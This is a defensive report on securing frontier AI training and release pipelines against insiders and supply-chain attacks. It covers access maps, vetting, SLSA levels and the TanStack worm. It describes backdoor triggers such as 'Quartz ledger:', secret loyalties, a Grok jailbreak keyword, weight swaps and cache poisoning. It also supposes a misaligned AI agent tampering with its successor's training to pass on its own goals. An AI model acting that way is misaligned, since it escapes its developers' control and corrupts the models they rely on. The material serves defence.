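# Protecting frontier AI training and release from insiders and pipeline compromise

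## How a frontier model is made and released, and where it can be tampered with

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Its developer uses code to train it on an enormous body of text and other data. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The pipeline is the chain of systems that does this work, from the first line of code to the released model. Staff and contractors work on the pipeline, which also relies on outside software, and anyone who controls the right part of it can secretly change the finished model.

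Such a change is a failure of integrity. Security engineers have three aims. Confidentiality means keeping secrets secret, availability means keeping a system running, and integrity means that nobody has changed a model, its data or its software secretly or without authority. A thief who copies the weights breaks confidentiality but leaves the model unchanged, while someone who alters the weights breaks integrity even if nothing is stolen. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that market incentives protect availability, because outages cost money, and that weight theft has had at least some serious study, but that companies and governments have paid too little attention to integrity. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), however, list integrity as an objective alongside the other two in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements for SL5. This is the highest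 of RAND's five Security Levels, which rise with the strength of the attacker.

### Sabotage, subversion and backdoors

Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering by its purpose into model sabotage, which makes a model less capable, reliable or efficient, and model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is usually easier to notice because a weakened model scores worse on tests, although Banerjee concedes in a separate essay that some damage could leave benchmark scores unchanged, and that engineers can't tell from a falling score where the problem began. Some subversion is also easy to notice, such as a crude political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger or condition is present, is much harder to find because the tester has to hit on the trigger.

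*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example of a backdoor. A small language model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But some of the training questions begin with the words "Quartz ledger:", and on those the model learns to agree with the user. If a user suggests Quito, the finished model answers Lima, unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it answers Quito. A working backdoor of this kind succeeds almost every time the trigger is present. Without the trigger, Khilar's models answer about 88% of questions correctly, as they would have with no backdoor, so the owner has no reason to look for one.

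Banerjee and Aarne's greatest long-term worry is secret loyalties, in which a model pursues an attacker's interests across many situations, with no fixed trigger for anyone to find. They doubted that the models of the time were capable enough to scheme in this way, but a narrow version is already possible. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open models to favour one politician under particular conditions. Auditors who could only question the models mostly missed the loyalty, while an AI monitor that read the training data picked out poisoned examples.

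### Hashes, signatures and provenance

Much of the defence relies on a few tools that software engineers already use. One is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The common SHA-256 method turns a file containing only the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. Capitalising the "h" produces a string that begins 185f8db3. A file of several hundred gigabytes gets a hash of the same length, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

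An attacker who can replace a file can often also replace the hash published beside it. Digital signatures address this with two matching keys. Suppose a release engineer sends the "hello" file to a colleague who runs the servers. The engineer's program combines the file's hash with a private signing key, a secret used to mark files as approved, and produces a signature that is sent with the file. The colleague has the public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. The colleague's program computes the hash of the file it receives and uses the public key to check that hash against the signature. The check fails if someone changed "hello" to "Hello" on the way. It would pass only if the attacker had also stolen the signing key and used it to sign the changed file.

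A model consists of many files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hash of every file and signs the whole list once. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the format, says it is useful because the team that trains a model is generally not the team that puts it into service, so the files change hands. IBM offers these signatures with its Granite models as an experimental feature. The command a user runs to check a signature specifies the IBM identity that should have signed, so it rejects valid signatures from anyone else.

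NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that several national cyber agencies issued jointly in March 2026, points out that hashes and signatures check data only against its source and do not reveal changes made before publication. A provenance attestation covers earlier steps, because it is a signed statement of which source, inputs and build system produced a file. A program can refuse any file whose attestation is missing or wrong.

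### One model, from source code to release

Imagine a developer at work on a model called Heron.

Heron starts as source code for preparing data, running the training and serving the result. Software engineers write this code and keep it in a shared repository. A build system then automatically fetches, compiles, tests and packages it into programs that run on the training cluster. The build system also downloads dependencies, which are pieces of outside software that a project runs as part of its own. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examined 48 open-source projects typical of AI work and found that together they pull in 11,508 packages, containing about 392 million lines of code, too much for any developer to read.

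SLSA, an industry specification for securing software production, distinguishes source integrity from build integrity. Source integrity means that the code reflects what the producer intended and went through the expected review. Build integrity means that the package was built from that code. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruders' implant on the build platform added malicious behaviour during each build, so a review of the source would have missed it. A tampered build of Heron's training program could corrupt the data as it loads or waste computing time. Cesarano and Monperrus add that a build system often holds credentials for software registries, model registries and live servers, so an attacker who compromises it could also reach every later stage.

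The next stage is data collection and pretraining, the long first phase in which Heron learns to predict text. Data engineers collect and filter the text, researchers configure the training run, and administrators maintain the cluster. Outsiders can also influence the model, because much of the text comes from the public web. According to Banerjee, xAI's Grok 4 would drop its safeguards when a user typed "!Pliny", because it had learned from the social network X, where the security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had posted many prompts for bypassing safeguards. Nothing suggests that Pliny intended this. An attacker could try the same thing deliberately, but would have little control over whether the text got through the filters.

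During training, the cluster regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and training state at one moment. Engineers restart from a checkpoint after a crash, so a person who can overwrite one can alter the rest of the run. Crude changes would probably show. Banerjee and Aarne note that adding random noise to the weights makes the model's prediction error jump, and developers log that error during training, though Banerjee suspects that developers in a hurry may not look. Because the weights change at every step, developers have no fixed hash to compare a live run against. Detecting subtler changes therefore calls for replay, which means rerunning part of the training from recorded inputs to see whether the same result appears.

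Post-training then turns Heron from a predictor of text into an assistant. Smaller teams train it on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often another AI model, scores Heron's attempts at tasks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists what a rogue person or AI model could corrupt at this stage: synthetic data, practice environments, alignment data, evaluations, training code and the AI graders. Screening datasets may miss a corrupted grader, because it can reward bad behaviour even when the datasets contain no bad examples. Most post-training data is private, and Banerjee and Aarne conclude that an attacker usually needs inside access to poison it. They also think such an attack is more likely to succeed than one through the public web, because the insider can study the filters first and developers may check private data less strictly.

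Evaluation staff test candidate versions of Heron, and a release gate lets a version through only if it meets set thresholds. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that the gate's settings, including the choice of tests and the pass marks, are in a configuration file in the pipeline. Someone who can edit that file can lower a pass mark, and someone who can change which checkpoint the tests load can have the evaluators examine a clean version of Heron while a different one is released.

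Before release, engineers convert the approved checkpoint for serving. They usually quantize it, storing each weight with less precision to save memory, and translate it into the format that the serving software expects. Both steps produce new files under the old name, so the approved hash no longer matches, and someone could hide tampering among the expected changes. Conversion, unlike training, can give the same output each time, so a second team can repeat it and compare the hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus count quantization among the steps that ordinary hash checks can cover.

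Finally, the operations team copies Heron to the servers. The main threat at this stage is a weight swap, in which an attacker replaces the approved weights with ones they prepared. Banerjee points out that a swap bypasses every protection of the training data. An attacker may also be able to leave the weights alone and instead change the routing rules, which determine which model version answers which customer, or add a backdoor's trigger to the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation).

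Developers can use several safeguards against tampering. Separation of duties divides a sensitive process so that no single role can complete it alone. For example, the engineer who trains Heron should have no power to release it. Multi-party approval is a rule, enforced by the system, that an action needs consent from two or more authorised people. It is called dual authorisation when two people are required. Remote attestation is cryptographic proof from a server's hardware of which firmware and software the server is running.

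### Written code and learned weights

A customer who distrusts ordinary software can read the source, or pay someone to read it, then rebuild the program and compare its hash with that of the copy they received. If the build is reproducible and the hashes differ, something is wrong.

Nobody can verify trained weights by reading or rebuilding them. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish artifacts whose behaviour follows from written logic from those whose behaviour comes from training, and only the first kind can be checked by inspection. A checkpoint is a huge list of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them what the model will do on a given input or what somebody intended it to do. Rebuilding fails because processors on large clusters add numbers in varying order, and the tiny rounding differences accumulate over millions of steps. Two honest runs of the same procedure therefore end with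 different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. An intruder inside the training cluster could produce a backdoored checkpoint with a valid chain of attestations, because the attestations certify a process that the intruder had already corrupted.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that nobody can check weights entry by entry, and recommends signing and recording both weights and training data so that platform operators at least know which checkpoint they are running. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a system that produces signed records of training runs, but acknowledges that a poisoned dataset in a valid format will pass because the system checks neither the quality of the data nor the intent behind it.

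Inspecting a model's weights can sometimes reveal a backdoor. Khilar's method compares a suspect model with the trusted model it came from and a handful of clean variants, and finds the word fragment that the changes in the weights respond to most. On two small models, it identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the suspect model. But an attacker who knew the method and trained against it defeated it without weakening the backdoor, and Khilar makes no claim for models much above a billion parameters. Khilar also reviews proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor could detect even with the full weights. The proofs cover attackers who construct the weights directly, and backdoors planted through training data may well be easier to detect. Swapping a model's weights is closer to the case the proofs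 cover.

For now, then, a developer who wants to trust Heron has to be able to trust the way Heron was made.

### Insiders, stolen credentials and poisoned software

A malicious insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it. In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern who "maliciously interfered" with the training of its AI models (Fortune, 2024). The company later sued, alleging that the intern had manipulated code and made unauthorised changes (Insurance Journal, 2024). According to Marketing-Interactive, the alleged motive was resentment over how the team shared out its resources, but the intern denied everything and blamed another intern. If the allegations are true, this was sabotage by a junior insider. Banerjee and Aarne are at least as concerned about executives, who can override security controls and pass off unusual access as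 a business need. Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned AI models as a distinct form of insider threat, though their draft does not yet include controls specific to them.

An outsider who steals an employee's credentials gets that employee's access. Background checks don't prevent this, because the employee has done nothing wrong. In the Codecov case, which SLSA cites, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage from which users downloaded the company's software. Requiring two people to approve an upload hinders such an attacker as much as it hinders a dishonest employee, provided the attacker has only one person's credentials.

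An attacker can start without an account at the developer by poisoning an outside software package and waiting for the developer's build system to fetch it. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in early 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency in the build pipeline of LiteLLM, an open-source library for connecting programs to AI models, to publish a backdoored release. The release collected cloud credentials and access keys from the machines that installed it, so one poisoned package could give attackers credentials at many other organisations.

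The controls below answer different parts of the problem, and most stages need more than one.

| Stage | Possible tampering | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and build | Malicious code change, poisoned dependency, hijacked build system | Independent code review, hash checks on dependencies, provenance attestations |
| Data and pretraining | Poisoned text, altered training code, overwritten checkpoint | Data screening, signed code on the cluster, signed checkpoints, replay |
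| Post-training | Corrupted examples, practice environments or graders | Multi-party approval for changes, logs that staff cannot edit |
| Evaluation | Lowered pass marks, tests run on a different checkpoint | Separation of duties, test results tied to the checkpoint's hash |
| Conversion for serving | Extra changes to the weights during quantization | Second, independent conversion and comparison of hashes |
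| Release and serving | Weight swap, altered routing or system prompt | Multi-party approval, signature checks on loading, remote attestation |

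## Finding out who could alter the model, and vetting and monitoring them

A developer can't vet and monitor everyone with the same care, so it first has to find out which people and programs could change Heron. Job titles are a poor guide. A junior engineer may still have full rights on a server from a project that ended last year, while the head of the department has no login there. The defender therefore draws up an access map, a table of who can change what, from the permissions that the systems actually enforce.

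### Drawing the access map

The defender first lists every asset that someone could alter to change the released model or to hide such a change. For Heron, these include the training code and data, the checkpoints, the settings of the release gate and the weights that the servers load. The list also includes the system that grants permissions, because anyone who controls it can give themselves access to the rest.

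The map lists every account that can add to, overwrite or delete each asset. Many of these accounts belong to programs, such as the one that copies approved weights to the servers. Anyone who can log in as such a program, or edit the code it runs, can do whatever the program can do, so that person has to be on the map too.

A check of who can alter a model can easily miss old accounts. In 2024 a company in Beijing moved its AI short-drama team to a new server cluster and told the staff in three notices that they would lose access to the old one. According to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), an engineer surnamed Wang acknowledged the notices, but Wang's old username and password still worked a month later. Wang logged in, came across another team's directory and used top administrator rights to delete everything in it. The maintenance staff took seventeen hours to notice, and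 by then 89 terabytes of training material and in-house models had gone. Prosecutors argued that Wang wanted space to run an acquaintance's models on the company's computers, and a court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison. Deletion on that scale is hard to miss, but someone with the same rights could have changed a few files without drawing attention. Wang's access would have appeared in a map based on the cluster's own list of accounts, but not in one based on the notices.

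The last step is to mark every path that one account can complete alone. A path is a series of actions that ends in a changed model, and an account can complete it alone if no step needs anyone else's consent. The map below has five roles and six assets. "Alone" means the account can change the asset without anyone else's consent, and "with approval" means the system requires a colleague's consent.

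| Account | Training code | Training data | Checkpoints | Test settings | Released weights | Permission settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | With approval | – | Alone | – | – | – |
| Data engineer | – | Alone | – | – | – | – |
| Evaluator | – | – | – | Alone | – | – |
| Cluster administrator | – | – | Alone | – | – | Alone |
| Release program | – | – | – | – | Alone | – |

The six cells marked "alone" give seven paths, where a path is an account combined with an asset through which it can change the model. The researcher, the data engineer and the release program have one path each, and the administrator has four. One of the administrator's paths is direct access to the checkpoints. The other three come from control of the permission settings, which the administrator can use to gain access to the training data and the released weights, and to switch off the approval rule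 on the training code. The evaluator's cell adds no path, because lowering a pass mark may let a bad model through but doesn't create one.

Suppose the developer removes two permissions. The administrator can no longer change the permission settings without a second person's consent, which closes three paths. The researcher can still read checkpoints but can't overwrite them, which closes another and leaves three open. If the developer had instead removed the evaluator's access to the test settings and the data engineer's access to the data, six paths would remain and the data engineer couldn't work.

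The number of remaining paths depends on what the map includes. If the administrator can log in to the machine that runs the release program, they still have a path to the released weights, so four paths remain instead of three. A real map would also have many more rows, including one for the training job that saves the checkpoints.

Read access can also help an attacker alter the model. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack in which Chinese operatives steal the credentials of several pretraining engineers and use them to study the developer's data filters. They then fill public code repositories with poisoned text that will pass the filters. Because they never write to anything the developer owns, checking only who has write access would not reveal them. The developer should also list who has read access, at least for the filters.

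### Who might use these paths

An aggrieved employee already has access to whatever their account permits. For example, an angry researcher could damage the checkpoints of a rival colleague's training run. They also know the team's habits, including which faults colleagues tend to blame on the hardware.

An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service has the same permissions but may have more help and more patience. The service could prepare the poisoned data itself, or tell its recruit to apply for a job with better access. Recruits may want to steal secrets rather than alter the model. The OpenAI engineer whose arrest TechSpot reported in October 2026 is accused of spying with a hidden recording device, not tampering. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to Ifeng.

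Executives may not appear on the map, since many have no reason to log in to a training cluster, but they can order exceptions. If the administrator has to obey when the chief executive orders an approval rule switched off, the chief executive can in practice act alone. The map should therefore record who can order an exception and whether anyone can refuse. Banerjee and Aarne expect the temptation to be greatest after a sudden jump in capability, when an executive with a secretly loyal model could automate influence operations or set agents to work for personal ends. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as examples of concentrated power without accountability. All three were corporate frauds, so they support the general point about weak oversight more than the specific fear about AI. Volkswagen is the closest match, because its cars ran software that recognised an emissions test and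 behaved differently during it, much as a backdoored model might. Banerjee and Aarne add that junior researchers and engineers also pose a risk, because they work directly on the weights and data and attract less attention than executives.

An outsider who steals several employees' credentials can combine their permissions. But they don't know the team as well as a colleague would, and may give themselves away by logging in from an unusual location or looking around too much.

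An AI agent has the same access as the account it runs under. If a researcher starts an agent under their own username, nobody can tell from the logs which of them made a change, so agents need separate accounts and separate rows on the map. Thiergart and colleagues design their SL5 draft mainly for a developer that is close to automating AI research, where models write and run experiments themselves. Banerjee and Aarne worried that a misaligned agent in that position would tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. As with secret loyalties, they doubted that models could do this yet, but they expected agents to have plenty of opportunities unless developers added safeguards.

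Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely to carry out an integrity attack. States have strong motives and large budgets, and they have attacked nuclear programmes and industrial control systems before. The main restraint is the risk of exposure, which could bring diplomatic consequences and retaliation. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to attempt an attack, because legal penalties deter people but those who do act are well placed to succeed. They give terrorist groups the same rating but expect them to succeed less often, since most could manage only crude poisoning of public data. They don't count ordinary criminals among the main threats, because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort.

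The public record can do little to test these judgements. Employees who wreck a colleague's work tend to get caught, but a state that successfully planted a backdoor would leave no case to count. The legal deterrent is also uncertain. Banerjee and Aarne themselves note that American courts have apparently never tested whether the main computer-crime statute covers an employee who subverts a model through access the employer granted.

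### The ByteDance intern

The best-documented case of an insider interfering with model training is the one at ByteDance, and the versions of it differ widely.

SHINE's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* describes an internal company memo of 5 November 2024. ByteDance alleged that an intern surnamed Tian tampered with code in June and July of that year, seriously disrupting the training of models in a research project, because he resented how the team divided resources. The company dismissed him in August and informed his university.

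By then much larger claims were circulating. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, put the damage at $10 million, and rumours in China said the sabotage had affected 8,000 processors. 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, recalls that ByteDance called these claims gross exaggerations. The company said the interference had affected only its commercial technology team's research, not its main models or its online business.

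ByteDance then sued in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. It said it sued because Tian would not acknowledge how serious his actions were. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the sum matched the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power.

In October 2026 the former intern, Tian Keyu, admitted that he had interfered. He had at first denied everything, and had since founded an AI company. According to 杨's summary of a podcast interview, he said that a newer intern had been stopping other people's programs, that the team's managers had done nothing about it, and that he had used GPT to write a program that stopped or froze the newer intern's jobs. He said he did this about five times in ten days. He denied wanting the computing power for himself, though IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays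 an interview with Bloomberg, reports that he said he hoped to free some for other researchers.

The trial court found that Tian had broken his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. It rejected the claim for 8 million yuan and the demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Several outlets report that he also lost all his internship pay, but Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals that pay plus some of the company's legal costs, so it may already include the lost pay. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

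Former colleagues, three of them named, make much graver claims in a joint document. They allege that the trouble began in March 2024, lasted for months and affected two projects, one of them a large video model. They say Tian used administrator rights and a shared directory to alter files, and disguised the results as random faults. 凤凰网科技 checked the three witnesses' public profiles and found that two were joint first authors on the video project, which supports their claim to have been there but doesn't prove their allegations. 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) stresses that the allegations come from one side only. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had answered them when these reports appeared.

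The document also says the team discovered the interference on 30 July 2024, when it found altered code on one machine while looking into a failed run. The machine's login records showed that only its owner and Tian had used it. Until then, the colleagues say, Tian had been attending the meetings where the team tried to work out what was going wrong. If that account is accurate, engineers spent months looking for a technical fault before anyone checked who had logged in.

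The dispute over scale makes little difference to the access map, because even by Tian's own account, an intern could stop a colleague's training run without anyone's consent, and did so about five times before he lost his access.

### Five sensitivity levels

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues gives every position a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how much access it has to the most sensitive models and the infrastructure that protects them. The developer reviews these levels every year and whenever a position's duties or access change significantly. An access map supplies much of the information needed to set the levels. Heron's cluster administrator has four of the seven paths, so that position belongs near the top of the scale even if it is junior.

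| Level | Vetting | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary company access | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Non-disclosure agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form and checks | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | Also reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and with referees | Also notice of travel, acknowledgement of dual authorisation |
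| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | As for SenL-4 | Also special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is modeled on the SF-86, the long questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances, but the developer may check the answers only against sources a private company can lawfully use. Staff at SenL-1 are rescreened every 18 months, and staff at SenL-5 every 13 months. A move to a more sensitive job or a warning sign from monitoring also triggers rescreening. People re-sign their access agreements at least once a year.

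The developer monitors people more closely at higher levels. At the lowest level, monitoring consists of periodic criminal-record checks and account audits. At the highest, the developer closely watches what custodians do on the restricted systems that hold the weights. Only people at SenL-5 may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be present. People at SenL-4 and visiting suppliers need an escort.

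The draft also requires an insider-threat programme with staff from information security, personnel security, physical security, human resources and the legal department. The programme can have a person's access suspended when the warning signs are serious enough. Human resources is included because, according to the underlying US government standard, lasting resentment and quarrels with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. The ByteDance case fits this pattern. The company gave resentment as the motive, and Tian says that team members had complained to a manager about the other intern without result. Acting on that complaint might have prevented the sabotage with less effort than monitoring.

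British practice puts similar weight on what happens after the initial checks. The UK government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* (2021), a guide for companies whose staff hold security clearances, calls this aftercare. It says aftercare includes continued monitoring, welfare and disciplinary procedures, and a good security culture across the organisation, as well as annual forms.

### What vetting can miss, and what it costs

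Vetting looks mostly at a person's past. It can find debts, false references or a criminal record, but a foreign service will prefer recruits with none of these, and a grievance may begin long after the checks. A private employer also can't search intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five levels as the closest the private sector can get to a government clearance, and they leave open whether that is enough for SL5. Developers might need classified contracts, arrangements to share information with the government, or new laws. The draft gives the weakness of private vetting as a particular reason to require dual authorisation for sensitive operations.

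Only the scheme's limits on access and its monitoring apply to AI agents, since an agent has no referees to interview and no travel to report.

Vetting and monitoring intrude considerably on staff privacy. A programme that searches personnel files for signs of resentment will mostly examine people who have done nothing wrong, and the US standard warns of serious privacy concerns and calls for lawyers to take part. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure how much of the monitoring they propose would be feasible under state privacy laws in California, where several frontier developers are based, or in Illinois. They also haven't settled how to screen foreign citizens and staff in overseas offices to an equivalent standard.

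That last problem matters for hiring, because American AI developers employ many researchers from abroad. An article in Just Security argues that developers can manage the risk without excluding foreigners if they vet people according to the access they will have. It cites US arms-export rules, under which nationality alone doesn't bar an employee from technical data. The rules allow employers, for example, to screen employees for substantive contacts with certain countries, such as regular travel there. Even so, an applicant with family in one of those countries will face more questions than other applicants, and may prefer an employer that asks fewer.

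Heavy monitoring can also damage the trust it relies on. Colleagues are often the first to notice that someone is angry, in debt or behaving oddly, and they may keep quiet if they think a report will end a friend's career. Staff who expect to lose access if they disclose a foreign contact have a reason to hide it. A developer can limit this damage by keeping the number of sensitive positions small. Closing a path on the access map may leave one fewer person to interview and watch. But Banerjee and Aarne, discussing data filters, warn that dividing up knowledge slows the work and concentrates power in the few people who still see the whole.

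Executives are the hardest people for an insider-threat programme to cover, because its staff usually answer, directly or indirectly, to the executives they might have to investigate. The SL5 draft creates a similar difficulty by letting a company's own chief security officer certify its secure buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A programme meant to cover the chief executive needs a way to report to the board without the chief executive's permission, and the administrators who carry out orders need the right to refuse an exception that nobody else has approved.

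## Protecting the build system and its outside software

Some of the accounts on Heron's access map belong to the build system rather than to a person, so interviews and vetting can't screen them. An attacker has good reasons to want control of the build system. It automatically runs code that other people wrote, including the installation scripts of outside packages. It holds credentials for fetching private code and uploading finished programs. Other systems trust its output, so the training cluster will run a program from the build system that it would reject from an engineer's laptop.

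The best-known victim of such an attack is SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software. In 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had put an implant on its build platform, though its source code was clean. SolarWinds had signed the tampered program and sent it out as an ordinary update, so a customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

### The TanStack attack

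TanStack is a collection of free software for building web interfaces, which its maintainers publish on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that it is downloaded more than 177 million times a week. On 11 May 2026, an attacker who had no account with the project published malicious versions of 42 of its packages through the project's own release pipeline. TanStack's *Postmortem*, which the maintainer Tanner Linsley published the same day, gives the sequence of events in UTC.

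Anyone can copy an open-source project, edit the copy and ask the maintainers to accept the change. The attacker started this way at 10:49, proposing what looked like a small simplification to TanStack's code. TanStack's main tests didn't run, because a newcomer's code needs a maintainer's approval first and no maintainer gave it. Another automatic job, which measured the size of the packages, didn't need approval. It built the attacker's version of the code, and the build process ran that code.

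The measuring job had no permission to change TanStack's source, but it could save files to a cache of downloaded packages that the project's jobs share to save time. At 11:29 it saved 1.1 gigabytes of poisoned files under the label that the release pipeline would use to retrieve its cache. Two minutes later the attacker edited the proposal so that it changed nothing, closed it and deleted the branch, but the poisoned cache remained.

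At 19:15 a maintainer accepted an unrelated, legitimate fix, which started the release pipeline. The pipeline loaded the cache and ran the attacker's code. TanStack's pipeline obtained a short-lived npm token whenever it needed to publish, so there was no permanent password to steal. The attacker's code took this token from the build machine's memory and used it to send malicious packages straight to npm, even though failed tests made the pipeline skip its own publishing step. A second legitimate fix started another run with the same poisoned cache, and by 19:26 npm had received 84 malicious versions, two for each package.

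Outside researchers raised the alarm at about 19:50. TanStack had no alert on its own releases. It also couldn't withdraw most of the packages, because npm doesn't let publishers remove a package that others depend on. People could still install them until npm's staff intervened. Linsley thinks the project was lucky that the malicious code broke the tests, since a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

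The attack depended on a job that ran strangers' code, a cache that this job shared with the release pipeline, and a publishing token that the build could access. TanStack says the attack would have failed if any one of these had been missing. All three were known weaknesses, and GitHub, which hosts the project, had warned about the first for years.

### How it reached AI developers

Installing one of the packages also ran a program that searched the machine for cloud credentials, code-repository tokens and login keys. According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of TanStack's security advisory, the program then looked up other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. The worm spread to more than 170 packages.

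The worm's victims included the French AI developer Mistral. Mistral (2026) traced the infection to a developer's device and found no impact on its infrastructure. But the worm produced infected versions of the software kits that customers use to connect their programs to Mistral's models. The JavaScript versions were harmless because they referred to a nonexistent file. The Python version worked, and on Linux machines it began collecting credentials as soon as a program loaded it.

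The attackers also got into a system that Mistral uses to manage its code. TechRadar reports that the company confirmed the compromise but said the affected data was not part of its core code. The hackers, a group called TeamPCP, offered the stolen data for sale and threatened to publish it if no one bought it. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that in September Mistral denied a second breach, and that the code then on sale looked much like May's leak. Mistral has reported no change to any model, but an attacker who wants to change one later could use stolen source code to learn how the pipeline works and where its checks are.

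OpenAI told The Hacker News that the malware had reached two employees and taken a limited amount of credential material from the code repositories they could access. It later rotated its signing certificates. The intruders also demanded a ransom from Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. According to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), they got into its GitHub environment but not into customers' production systems.

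In August, Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, and accused them of being leading members of TeamPCP. The police say the group compromised more than a thousand organisations in a series of attacks, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). If the accusation is right, attacks of this kind don't require a state's resources.

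### Why valid provenance did not help

The SLSA specification's maintainers confirm that TanStack's malicious packages carried valid provenance attestations (SLSA, 2026). The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release pipeline and the hosted machine that ran it. A customer who required packages to come from that exact pipeline would still have accepted the malicious ones.

The attestations were accurate because the packages came from TanStack's pipeline, which the attacker had corrupted. Provenance can still expose an impostor who uploads a package from somewhere else, because they can't get an attestation that names the real pipeline.

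A failed pipeline run shouldn't publish anything. Both runs in this attack failed, so a simple alert for publishing from a failed run might have caught it. SLSA's maintainers estimate that such an alert would have detected the attack within minutes, but the standard tools for verifying provenance don't check whether a run succeeded. An attacker whose code passed the tests would have avoided the alert.

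### The SLSA build levels

SLSA uses Levels 0 to 3 to grade how a producer builds a package. SLSA's *Build* sets out what each level requires. These levels are unrelated to RAND's Security Levels.

| Level | Requirement | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Anything |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes, such as building the wrong version | Anyone can forge the record |
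| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Changes after the build | Tampering during the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Most tampering during the build | Malicious source code, bad dependencies, dishonest platform administrators |

Kurmi (2026), of StepSecurity, the security company that detected the attack, described the TanStack attestations as Level 3, as did other reports. SLSA's maintainers reject this. They rate npm's built-in provenance at Level 2, and the platform behind it broke the Level 3 isolation rules because one build could plant files in a cache that another build used, and code inside a build could reach the signing identity. They conclude that a true Level 3 platform would have prevented the cache poisoning.

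Level 3 applies only to a single package, so a Level 3 program can contain a Level 0 dependency. SLSA's designers chose this because otherwise nobody could reach a level until every upstream supplier had reached it. Level 3 also guarantees only that the platform runs the build as the producer set it up, even if that setup is dangerous, so it does not cover a job that runs strangers' code, like the one at TanStack.

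It also moves trust from one group of people to another. On GitHub, a project can currently reach Level 3 by having its developers call a shared build procedure instead of writing their own. Individual developers can then do less harm, but whoever controls the shared procedure can affect every project that uses it.

An early draft of SLSA had a Level 4, which called for pinned dependencies, builds without network access, and reproducible builds. The current version requires none of these, so a developer facing the same enemies as Heron has to add them itself.

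### Controlling which outside packages get in

Pinning takes the least effort of these controls. The developer lists an exact version and hash for every package, including the packages that those packages need, and the build system rejects any file that doesn't match. Without pinning, a project may specify a label such as "version 45", and whoever controls the package can change which code that label refers to. In March 2025 attackers compromised changed-files, a tool used by more than 23,000 code repositories. Packagist's *Securing our GitHub Actions workflows with zizmor* reports that most of those repositories relied on a movable label, and that those that had pinned the tool to a hash were unaffected.

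A pinned package gets no security fixes until someone updates its hash. The new hash is only as trustworthy as the review behind it, and a developer with thousands of dependencies can't review every update closely. The Eclipse Foundation adds that some pinned tools download other, unpinned software when they run.

A waiting period can block some of the malware that reviewers miss. The build system refuses any package version that has been public for less than a set time, such as seven days, which gives others time to find malware in it. Mistral's infected JavaScript packages were available for just over three hours, from 22:45 on 11 May until 01:53 the next morning, according to GitLab's advisory database. The infected Python package was available for less than four hours, so a one-day wait would have kept all of them out.

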